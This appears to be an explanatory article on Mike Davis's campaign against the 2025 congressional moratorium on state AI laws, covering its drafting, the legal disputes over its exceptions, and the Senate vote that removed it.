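# Mike Davis and the Campaign Against the 2025 Moratorium on State AI Laws

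## Mike Davis, the Article III Project and the proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause, which became known as the moratorium, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and an ally of President Donald Trump, called it "AI amnesty" because it would have removed state rules on AI companies without replacing them with federal rules. He campaigned against it with Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide who hosts the political show *War Room*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

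The fight split Trump's movement. The tech right, a loose group of investors, executives, officials and policy advocates, wants light regulation of AI and one national rule. The populist right, whose best-known voices include Bannon and Davis, distrusts the large technology companies. Attempts to override state AI laws continued after the vote, as did the quarrel between the two camps.

### Davis before 2025

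Davis worked in the politics of judicial appointments before he took up AI. He grew up in Iowa, clerked for Neil Gorsuch on a federal appeals court and later at the Supreme Court, and in 2017 became chief counsel for nominations to Senator Chuck Grassley, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the Article III Project, while in that job he led the Senate confirmation of Justice Brett Kavanaugh and of a record number of circuit court judges. He left Grassley's staff in January 2019 and founded the Article III Project, named after the article of the Constitution on the federal courts. The group defends judges it regards as constitutionalist, opposes adding seats to the Supreme Court, and fights nominees it regards as outside the mainstream.

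Davis also campaigned against large technology companies. The home page of the Article III Project lists "Fight Big Tech" among its priorities and links to the Internet Accountability Project, another non-profit that Davis started. That group appeared in late 2019, described itself as a conservative group for tougher privacy rules and stronger antitrust enforcement, and declined to name its donors. One of them was the software company Oracle, which gave between $25,000 and $99,999, according to *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Oracle had competed with Amazon for a Pentagon cloud contract and was in a long copyright dispute with Google, so it had commercial reasons to want both companies under pressure.

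Both groups were small, and together they had raised about $1 million as of 2022, according to a Washington Post profile of Davis that the ABA Journal carried in October 2024. Davis's allies mattered more than his budget. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that he was an old friend of Gail Slater, Trump's choice to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, and had worked with her in earlier political fights against the bigger Silicon Valley companies. Davis also does corporate work. Fortune (2025) reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise named him in a court filing as one of its advisers on its merger with Juniper Networks.

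In 2025 Davis's main platform on AI was *War Room*, where he was a frequent guest. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article for The Verge, Nguyen writes that the show mobilizes its audience to press Republican lawmakers in real time, and that Davis was close enough to Trump to text the administration directly. Davis does not personally represent the president. The Verge first called him Trump's lawyer and corrected the error on 11 July 2025.

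### Preemption and the budget route

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law on the same matter. Preemption is implied when state and federal law conflict or when Congress means to occupy a whole field, and express when a statute names the state laws it displaces. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the moratorium was express preemption.

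Congress often pairs preemption with a federal standard, as it did with food labels in 1990, but the moratorium included none. According to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation by the newsletter Obsolete, Congress had never really preempted state laws without replacing them before. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without putting a federal tax in their place. That act is a precedent, but a much narrower one, because it left the states' non-tax powers over internet companies intact.

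Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because it would need fewer votes there. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a separate bill banning state AI laws would have needed votes from at least seven Democrats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for changes to spending, revenue and the debt limit, caps the time for debate and lets a bill pass by simple majority. Republicans were already using it for Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. As part of that package, the ban could pass without Democratic votes, provided it counted as a budget measure.

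### From R Street to the House

Obsolete traces the idea to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In a May 2024 blog post, he proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI also suggested preemption, but paired it with a strong federal standard, according to Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. The task force's Republican co-chairman, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, still insisted on that pairing in February 2025. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he told a technology conference. He later became a leading advocate of the moratorium in the House.

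In the meantime, the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for some form of federal preemption. The trade group TechNet explicitly asked for a moratorium, but only on state laws about developing the most advanced models, and only until there were national standards. Two people who spoke anonymously to Obsolete gave different accounts of who pushed hardest. A political consultant to the opponents described a coordinated effort by companies facing bills in several states, while a technology lobbyist credited Andreessen Horowitz and called the clause a "fluke". The documents support only the claim that Thierer supplied the concept and several companies wanted something like it.

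Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea publicly in Congress on 8 May 2025, when he asked witnesses at a hearing whether they would support a moratorium. He later said he would put a ten-year version in his own AI bill. The House acted first: on 11 May, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text containing the ban. Tech Policy Press reported that an amendment to remove it failed in committee. The committee approved the package on 14 May.

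### The House text

The committee's version would have barred states and their subdivisions, such as cities and counties, from enforcing any law "regulating" AI for ten years. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the drafters limited the ban before the floor vote to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May, 215 to 214.

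The ban is section 43201(c) of *HR 1* as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives. It covers any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause barred enforcement, so a legislature could still have passed an AI law and left it unenforced until the ten years ended. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, overstates the clause's reach by arguing that it cut off even the possibility of new state laws. Hung also quotes the committee's wording, which lacked the House-passed version's exception for criminal penalties.

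The ban was broad because of its definitions. It defined an automated decision system as any computation based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling that produces "a simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, meant to replace or materially influence a human decision. Statistical modeling and data analytics are much older than the chatbots that prompted the debate. The definition covers ordinary credit scores and formulas that rank job applicants.

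Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, tested the wording against laws the states had already passed:

- An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring would probably have fallen.
- So would a Utah law that makes businesses disclose, in some circumstances, that a customer is dealing with generative AI.
- A Texas privacy law was a possible casualty, because it lets people opt out of automated profiling.
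- California's rules for its own agencies' use of generative AI would probably have survived, since they do not appear to regulate interstate commerce.

These predictions about how courts would rule come from one analyst, Haykel, who wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbied against the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer, on the other side of the debate, agree that the definitions are broad.

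The exceptions are harder to read than either side's summaries suggest. The House text leaves states free to enforce any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. Any other law that regulates AI has to meet these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement so that people adopt AI more easily.
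- It places no substantive requirement on AI, whether about design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax. There are two exemptions: requirements under federal law, and requirements in a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
- Any fee or bond it charges is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A generally applicable law, such as a state ban on deceptive business practices, treats AI like any other technology or conduct. Frazier and Thierer present the conditions as separate exceptions, so that meeting one is enough, and Haykel reads them in much the same way. But the bill joins them with "and", so read literally, it requires a law to meet all of them. A general consumer protection law would then fail the first condition, because nobody passed it to help AI.

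A court could also have spared such laws by finding that a general statute does not "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer thought judges might do so, since courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. But they noted that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption. Supporters of the moratorium most often promised that these general laws would survive, but the drafting left real doubt about whether they would.

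### The Senate's funding condition

The House could pass the ban as it stood, but in the Senate it was subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps matter "extraneous" to the budget out of reconciliation bills. If a senator objects to a provision, the chamber's parliamentarian advises whether it breaks the rule, and keeping a provision that does takes 60 votes. Frazier and Thierer judged the moratorium most vulnerable on two of the rule's six tests. A provision fails one if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, and the other if any such change is merely incidental to a policy goal. The ban itself spent nothing, so the best defense of the House version was that the same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

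Cruz rewrote the clause to tie it directly to spending. His text, released on 5 June, replaced the ban with the loss of federal broadband money for any state that enforced AI regulations. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet access in underserved areas. The rewrite kept most of the House definitions and exceptions but, as Haykel points out, dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

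Many in Washington, including Vice President JD Vance, still expected the parliamentarian to reject the moratorium. She approved it on the weekend of 21 and 22 June. Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete he had "never seen that before".

The argument then turned to how much money a state could lose. Cruz's text created a new $500 million fund, but BEAD already had $42.5 billion to distribute. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole put the whole program at risk. According to Obsolete, the language might have let the Commerce Department withdraw existing grants and attach the AI condition to them, even for states that took none of the new money.

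On 26 June the parliamentarian reopened her decision. The next revision let a state regulate AI and keep its existing grant if it declined the new fund, but a state that accepted any part of the fund put its entire BEAD allocation at risk. Montana and New York were due similar totals from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. The condition therefore put the most pressure on rural states, many of them Republican.

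### The two camps in late June

Cruz led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, and Obernolte and Guthrie were its main sponsors in the House. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also supported it. Other advocates outside Congress included R Street, the Abundance Institute, the American Innovators Network and Andreessen Horowitz. The American Edge Project, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, spent seven figures on advertisements. Obsolete also cited Financial Times reporting that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium.

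Republican opposition had grown since 3 June, when Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it and threatened to oppose the final version. The House Freedom Caucus, the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also came out against the ban. Seventeen governors and 37 state attorneys general sent letters of protest to the Senate's Republican leaders.

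On 27 June, The Texas Tribune listed four Republican senators among the most ardent opponents: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn and Hawley had just written to the majority leader, John Thune, to object, and Hawley had gone on Bannon's show to promise an amendment removing the clause. The amendment would pass if four Republicans joined all 47 Democrats in supporting it. Opponents also worried that Thune might restore the clause at the last minute in a final package of Republican amendments, which senators usually approve along party lines.

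## The ten-year ban: Davis's objections and the replies

Davis argued against the ten-year ban in a seven-minute exchange on *War Room* on 23 June 2025. He said Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had already enjoyed "antitrust amnesty" and immunity under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He argued that state attorneys general, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were finally going after these companies, and that the companies now wanted another exemption. RedState (2025), a conservative site that sided with Davis and transcribed parts of the exchange, quotes him predicting "open season" on conservative users, conservative media and American creators.

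Much of Davis's argument is a prediction about the ban's legal effects, which anyone can check against the bill. The rest is a judgment about whether AI companies deserve trust. Supporters of the ban mostly argued instead about what 50 sets of state rules would do to the AI industry.

### The case for one national rule

Frazier and Thierer began with the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. A company that sells software nationwide has to track all of these bills and comply with those that pass. Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills, in New York and Illinois, that would each have imposed its own reporting requirements and regular outside audits on AI developers. They argued that such costs add up quickly, especially for startups and smaller labs.

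In a post of 9 May that the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) reproduced, Cruz wrote that more regulation would stifle small AI companies and that "Big Tech giants" would "corner the market". If Cruz was right, the state laws Davis defended would have helped the companies Davis was fighting.

The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, though, because most bills never become law. MultiState, in *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*, counted 99 AI-related state laws passed in 2024 and another 61 by mid-May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws on automation, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles. That is still a lot of laws, but no single company has to comply with all of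 them. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can ignore the rules on election deepfakes.

Neither Cruz nor Frazier and Thierer gave a figure for the cost of compliance. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, conceded that small firms' worries "may not be baseless" but argued that the largest companies would gain at least as much from a ban.

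The supporters had a stronger argument about interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. Frazier and Thierer cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stops states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrides state rules that keep companies from offering telecommunications services. A chatbot, like an airline, serves customers in many states at once. But those acts dealt with defined industries that federal agencies also oversaw, while the ban covered a technology that people use in hiring, medicine, housing and elections. In *Policy analysis*, an early reading of the House proposal for IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan called AI's connection to interstate commerce "almost certainly more attenuated" than that of taxes on online sales. According to the AP, Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in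 Minnesota, pointed out that many other industries already cope with differing state and local rules.

Some Republicans worried more about which states would write the rules than about how many rules there would be. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump and marketing chief of the startup Uncensored AI, wrote that the moratorium would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China". Cruz's main example was Colorado, whose law requires companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems do not discriminate. He said it "turns AI into the left's DEI police", a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. He also said a California bill would have crippled American AI, although the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed it.

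The House text would at least have bound every state alike. But under Cruz's version, as Heritage Foundation analyst Tutor (2025) noted in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, California, with its $325 billion budget, could turn down the federal broadband money and go on regulating AI.

### What "amnesty" would have covered

An amnesty usually forgives wrongs already committed, whereas the House clause only suspended enforcement, which is why the Center for American Progress describes a moratorium as a pause. For someone with a claim, the difference could have been small. Many civil claims expire within a few years, and the bill did not extend those deadlines, so a person harmed in the first year of the ban might have missed the deadline to sue by the time it ended.

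Federal law would have stayed in force during the ban, including the rules against deceptive business practices and discrimination. Frazier and Thierer quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The House text also left state criminal law in force. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the drafters added the exception for criminal penalties after consulting consumer protection groups, partly with child sexual abuse material in mind.

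The dispute was over ordinary state civil suits for negligence, defective products, medical malpractice or deceptive sales. Frazier and Thierer said such suits could go ahead as before. Zweifel-Keegan, working from the committee's earlier text, also thought the drafters meant to spare any law that treats a harmful outcome the same way whether or not AI caused it.

In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, Brody (2025), a civil rights lawyer, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that "enforce" covers private lawsuits as well as action by state officials, because a state court that decides a private suit is applying state law. He also read the "and" between the exceptions' conditions literally, so an ordinary contract or negligence rule would not qualify for an exception because it does nothing to help AI. Replacing "and" with "or" would not fix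 the clause, since any law that charged AI companies no special fee would then be exempt from the ban.

Brody found a second fault in the exemption for generally applicable laws, which requires a law to treat AI and comparable non-AI systems the same way. He read the bill's definition of an automated decision system as covering any meaningful use of a computer. A comparable system would then have to work without a computer, and many online services have no such equivalent. He concluded that the ban would block all state civil law wherever someone makes meaningful use of a computer.

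A court would be unlikely to go that far, since judges try to avoid readings that leave an exception without effect. Brody acknowledged that courts might narrow the ban, but he expected the litigation to take at least five to ten years, about as long as the ban would have lasted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, had a similar worry about state privacy laws. She said in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that it was reasonable to think states could keep enforcing these laws, but risky to rely on courts to agree.

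Davis's word therefore fits the rules that states had written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's, but not federal law. Nobody in June 2025 could have said with confidence how many ordinary civil suits would survive.

### Copyright and the Copyright Office

Davis was already attacking AI companies over copyright the weekend the House committee released the ban. On Friday 9 May, the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, had published an advance version of a report on training AI models with protected works. The legal question was whether such training was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025), the office thought the answer would depend on which works a company used, where it got them, what it used them for, and how it controlled the model's output. The office believed that commercial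 use of "vast troves" of works to make competing content went beyond fair use, especially if the company had obtained them illegally. It still advised against government intervention for the time being, because companies were already striking licensing deals.

Trump fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. He had dismissed her superior, Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, that Thursday, and the administration gave no reason for firing Perlmutter, the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) reported. Davis wrote on Truth Social, Trump's social network, that "tech bros" were coming for creators' copyrights and that this was "100% unacceptable". Trump reposted the message, although it attacked his own decision.

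Nguyen, in *Elon Musk's apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired*, cites sources who were convinced that Elon Musk and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were behind the firings. This was the sources' inference, and Musk did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment. Populist Republicans and conservative media companies spent the weekend lobbying over the succession, and the acting replacements, including Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, were lawyers with little sympathy for the tech industry. Nguyen quotes Davis as a critic of the firing but does not credit him with the choice of successors. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Perlmutter sued Trump, arguing that her removal was unconstitutional.

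Davis told Nguyen that taking everyone's content for the profit of big platforms was "the opposite of fair use". The Copyright Office had been more careful than Davis, and its view did not bind the courts. In June Davis linked the complaint to the moratorium, calling the theft of copyrights "Big Tech's next play".

The ban's legal connection to copyright is weak. The federal Copyright Act already displaces state laws that create equivalent rights, so a ban on state AI laws could not have made copying legal and would not have ended the authors' lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI. RedState was mistaken to suggest that the ban would take away the states' power to stop companies from training on creators' work without payment, because the states had little such power.

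States can, however, protect creators in other ways. Starting in January 2026, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, which could help an author find out whether a company had used her books. The law applies only to AI, and *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) lists it among those the ban would have suspended. Citing this law would have supported Davis's argument better than the charge of theft did.

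Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice against unauthorized imitation, is a harder case. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the bill "explicitly and unambiguously" excluded the act as a law of general applicability, though the bill did not mention it. Cantwell thought the ban could cover such laws. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the act forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but that legislators obviously passed it because of AI, and no one knows how a court would classify it. Cruz therefore could not be certain that the act was excluded. Illinois's law on digital replicas was at greater risk than Tennessee's because it explicitly refers to generative AI.

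### The Florida and Texas social media laws

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limit how large platforms remove or demote their users' posts. Davis told the *War Room* audience that under the moratorium, "these AI companies can just ignore those laws".

The House bill could affect social media laws because its broad definition of an automated decision system covers the software that large platforms rely on to score posts, arrange them in a feed and flag some for removal. Tutor also read the definition as covering recommendation algorithms and warned that states could lose their laws on content moderation.

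The best reply is that the Florida and Texas laws apply whether a person or a program takes down a post. That would probably have exempted them from the moratorium under Zweifel-Keegan's reading of the exceptions, but it would not have under Brody's, because every social network runs on computers.

Davis's bigger difficulty was that the platforms did not have to obey the main provisions of either law in June 2025, because lower courts had blocked them on free speech grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis but indicated that Texas probably could not dictate how Facebook and YouTube moderate their main feeds. Conservative users therefore had no existing protection under these provisions for the ban to remove, though it might have deprived the two states of a power they were still fighting for in court.

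### Children

Davis accused AI companies of wanting to "harm kids for profit" when he told Nguyen what he had said to Trump's officials. He named no state law in that remark, but New York's SAFE for Kids Act would have been a good example. As Tutor explains, it requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors addictive algorithmic feeds. The law regulates the recommendation algorithm, so it clearly fits the House definition, and its penalties are civil, so the exception for criminal law would not have protected it. A court could have saved it only by reading the ban narrowly or its other exceptions broadly.

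Laws against sexual images of children were in less danger. Tutor counted 38 states that had extended theirs to AI-generated material, and the House text let states keep enforcing criminal penalties. Cruz dropped that exception, and the Center for American Progress warned that his version of the ban could apply to a Utah law that adds AI-generated images to the definition of child sexual abuse material. Cruz insisted that a similar Texas measure was safe because it was generally applicable. His argument was reasonable, since such a law bans the images regardless of the tool used to make them, but keeping the criminal exception would have settled the matter.

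Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had helped pass a new law to protect children from AI-related harms. Her first thought, she recalled in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, was that the moratorium would undo the law. The Texas legislature would not meet again for two years.

### China and the question of trust

Competition with China was the supporters' most urgent argument. Cruz said that if America lost the AI race, China would dominate the world economy for a generation. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s with helping American internet companies outgrow their European rivals, and he expected the same policy to work for AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the moratorium would let companies develop technology for the military and critical industries "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Sacks also publicly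 supported the measure, according to AP. Frazier and Thierer had warned in the online journal Lawfare that conflicting and costly state rules would weaken the country's "strategic base to compete with China", a passage quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

Davis answered in May, during the Copyright Office dispute. "We don't have to steal content to compete with China," he told Nguyen, just as America doesn't have to use slave labor to compete. On *War Room*, he said that Google and Meta had done "China's bidding with censorship" for years and were now only pretending to compete with China.

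Davis's comparison with slave labor makes a fair moral point, that a rival's advantage from wrongdoing doesn't justify doing the same wrong. But it responds to a demand for free training data, which the moratorium could not have provided. It doesn't address Cruz's claim that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers down. The conduct of Google and Meta, however bad, is also little evidence of how much those rules would burden a startup.

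Cruz's own evidence was weak. The internet boom had many causes besides light regulation, and few state AI laws had taken effect, so the damage was hard to measure. Neither side had established how much the state laws would cost or whether that cost would help China.

Better data would not have settled the whole dispute. Someone could accept every estimate of compliance costs and still think that protecting children or artists was worth the expense. Supporters and opponents also disagreed about who should bear the risk while Congress decided what to do. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on children's safety and copyright in AI, while the states had acted. Thierer saw that failure as a reason to hold the states back until there was a national policy.

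Thierer also saw a deeper divide. In R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, he said a growing group of conservatives was "fundamentally suspicious of the benefits of technological innovation". That does not describe Davis well. On *War Room* he objected to particular companies, which he accused of crushing competitors and silencing conservatives, and he expected them to behave the same way with AI. Paxton had a different objection. She told AP that she wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce that left states free to deal with the problems affecting their own residents.

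## The five-year compromise and the Senate vote of 1 July 2025

Marsha Blackburn spent the last week of June looking for a version of the moratorium that would spare Tennessee's laws. She privately sent Cruz a proposal, seen by Axios (2025), for a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, along with rules on civil suits and children's online safety. On Friday 27 June her office told Axios that "repeated attempts" to work with Cruz had failed and that she would offer an amendment to remove the clause (Axios, *Scoop*, 2025). Two days later she dropped that plan and accepted a five-year moratorium.

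In a statement to Axios (2025), Blackburn said that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She may also have wanted his help with her federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance it.

### What the compromise would have done

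The deal became amendment 2602 (Congressional Record, 2025). Like Cruz's earlier version, it applied only to states that took money from the new $500 million fund. The pause would now last five years from enactment. The definition of an automated decision system was as broad as before. States that took the money had to certify compliance, and the Commerce Department could withdraw grants from any that didn't comply.

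A state could still refuse the fund and keep regulating AI, but Cantwell doubted that states would have a real choice. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she warned that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could use his discretion to reject a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money.

The exceptions changed more, because the new text listed examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also listed common law, the judge-made rules behind most lawsuits over injuries and broken contracts. But the same sentence limited the exception to laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems,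 to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the new wording at 9:55 that Sunday night. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the exceptions would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

Arnold and Bullock's argument depends on which items in the list the burden test limits. If it limits only the last item, common law, the test doesn't apply to the ELVIS Act. They thought it limited the whole list, partly because a comma separates the test from the items before it. The comma is weak evidence, because it is missing from the clause as Cantwell's office quoted it. They also argued that common law is general by nature and would rarely burden AI more than anything else, so a test that applied only to common law would have little effect. The burden of the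 ELVIS Act, by contrast, falls almost entirely on AI companies.

Arnold and Bullock expected lawsuits even if courts preferred another reading, because any company facing enforcement could probably have sued to stop it. They also thought the test might endanger state laws on facial recognition and data protection. The law firm Goodwin (2025) agreed that the wording had "introduced new legal uncertainty".

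### A child-safety law under the burden test

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an addictive algorithmic feed, would have been a hard case. The amendment's definitions still covered the act, so New York would have needed an exception. It would have had a better opening argument for one than under the ten-year text, because the compromise named child online safety as a subject that states could still regulate.

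New York would then have had to satisfy the burden test. The act restricts only feeds that an algorithm arranges. A platform that showed posts in chronological order would have nothing to change, so the whole burden falls on automated systems. A social media company could have called that burden disproportionate by definition. New York could have answered that "disproportionate" means out of proportion to the harm, and that requiring a parent's consent is a modest demand. It could also have argued that Congress was unlikely to have listed child-safety laws only to cancel the exception a few words later. A court could reasonably have accepted either reading.

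A coalition of more than 130 organizations likewise warned that many child-safety laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators wrote them in response to new problems with algorithms. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* includes the coalition's statement and quotes Bannon and Davis calling the loophole "semi-truck sized".

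Davis told Bannon that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". That claim is hard to defend in the case of New York's SAFE for Kids Act. The original ten-year moratorium already threatened the act, and the compromise cut the moratorium to five years and gave New York a new defense.

Davis's claim is stronger for general laws. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, pointed out that the amendment applied the burden test even to long-standing common law. Someone suing over fraud or negligence involving AI might have had to argue about whether an old legal rule burdened the AI company too much. The ten-year text did not include this test, though it had its own drafting problems.

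Supporters denied that there was a loophole. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the new list only spelled out what the moratorium already exempted. It predicted the opposite abuse, that states would stretch the exception for general laws to regulate AI under another name. But it did not explain what the burden test meant or why the drafters had added it. Cruz told CFO Dive that the proposal protected consumers and creators "without giving the Left a backdoor", which suggests he wanted some limit on the exceptions.

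### From Davis's call to the vote

Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. According to Nguyen, Bannon thought this was a huge request. He had plenty of other things to cover in the budget bill, and he had assumed that any deal Blackburn accepted would satisfy populist Republicans. Davis's complaints about the text made him reconsider.

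Bannon, Davis and other guests spent hours on air attacking "AI amnesty" and telling viewers to contact their senators. Davis later told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts" with senators from their home states. Spread evenly, that would be 90 extra calls and messages per senator, enough to get an office's attention. But the figures come from Davis alone, and he did not say which senators the viewers contacted.

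As soon as Davis went off air that morning, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He said he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and that she did not have to compromise. Transformer reported that Davis also called her office.

Also that day, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, and Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. By 2 p.m., a Republican-connected tech lobbyist was texting Nguyen that Blackburn seemed ready to offer one as well.

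At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that Blackburn had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that Blackburn still supported it. Two hours later she confirmed that Bannon was right, and at 9 p.m. she filed her own amendment to remove the clause, with Cantwell as a cosponsor.

In her statement, published by Axios (2025), Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She feared it would let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that Congress should block state laws only after it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a federal privacy framework. Her objection was close to Davis's complaint about amnesty.

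Trump had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend. Its supporters hoped he would say so publicly, which could still have rescued it by giving hesitant Republicans political cover. Davis urged the administration to stay out of the fight. A rumor spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but by 3 a.m. he had said nothing.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that senators had been voting on the budget bill since about 9:30 on Monday morning. During the night, Cruz formally introduced the compromise and then withdrew it, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). Politico, quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, described a "visibly frustrated" Cruz blaming outside interests for the collapse and urging colleagues to remove the clause. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate adopted Blackburn's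 amendment by 99 votes to 1. It later passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

### Why the vote was so lopsided

With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats in the Senate, opponents needed four Republicans for a majority of 51. Three would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. That night the Senate rejected an amendment on private school scholarships 50 to 50.

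Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were three Republican opponents of the moratorium. Nguyen counts Susan Collins of Maine, who signed on to Blackburn's amendment late on Monday evening, as the fourth. The Congressional Record (2025) also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor, and Ron Johnson had opposed the moratorium in June. Supporters had almost certainly lost before the vote began. Republicans who liked the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

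In all, 52 Republicans voted against the moratorium, 48 more than its opponents needed. The margin is poor evidence of Davis's power, although Nguyen calls the vote "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital". Most of these senators voted after the outcome was clear, so their votes do not show that they agreed with Davis or feared Bannon's audience. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told PBS that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

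Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He may have supported a pause on state AI laws, but his vote alone doesn't prove it. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and had just decided to retire, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. But he was not rejecting every amendment, since he had earlier voted to let one on tax deductions for home educators go ahead.

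### Who changed Blackburn's mind

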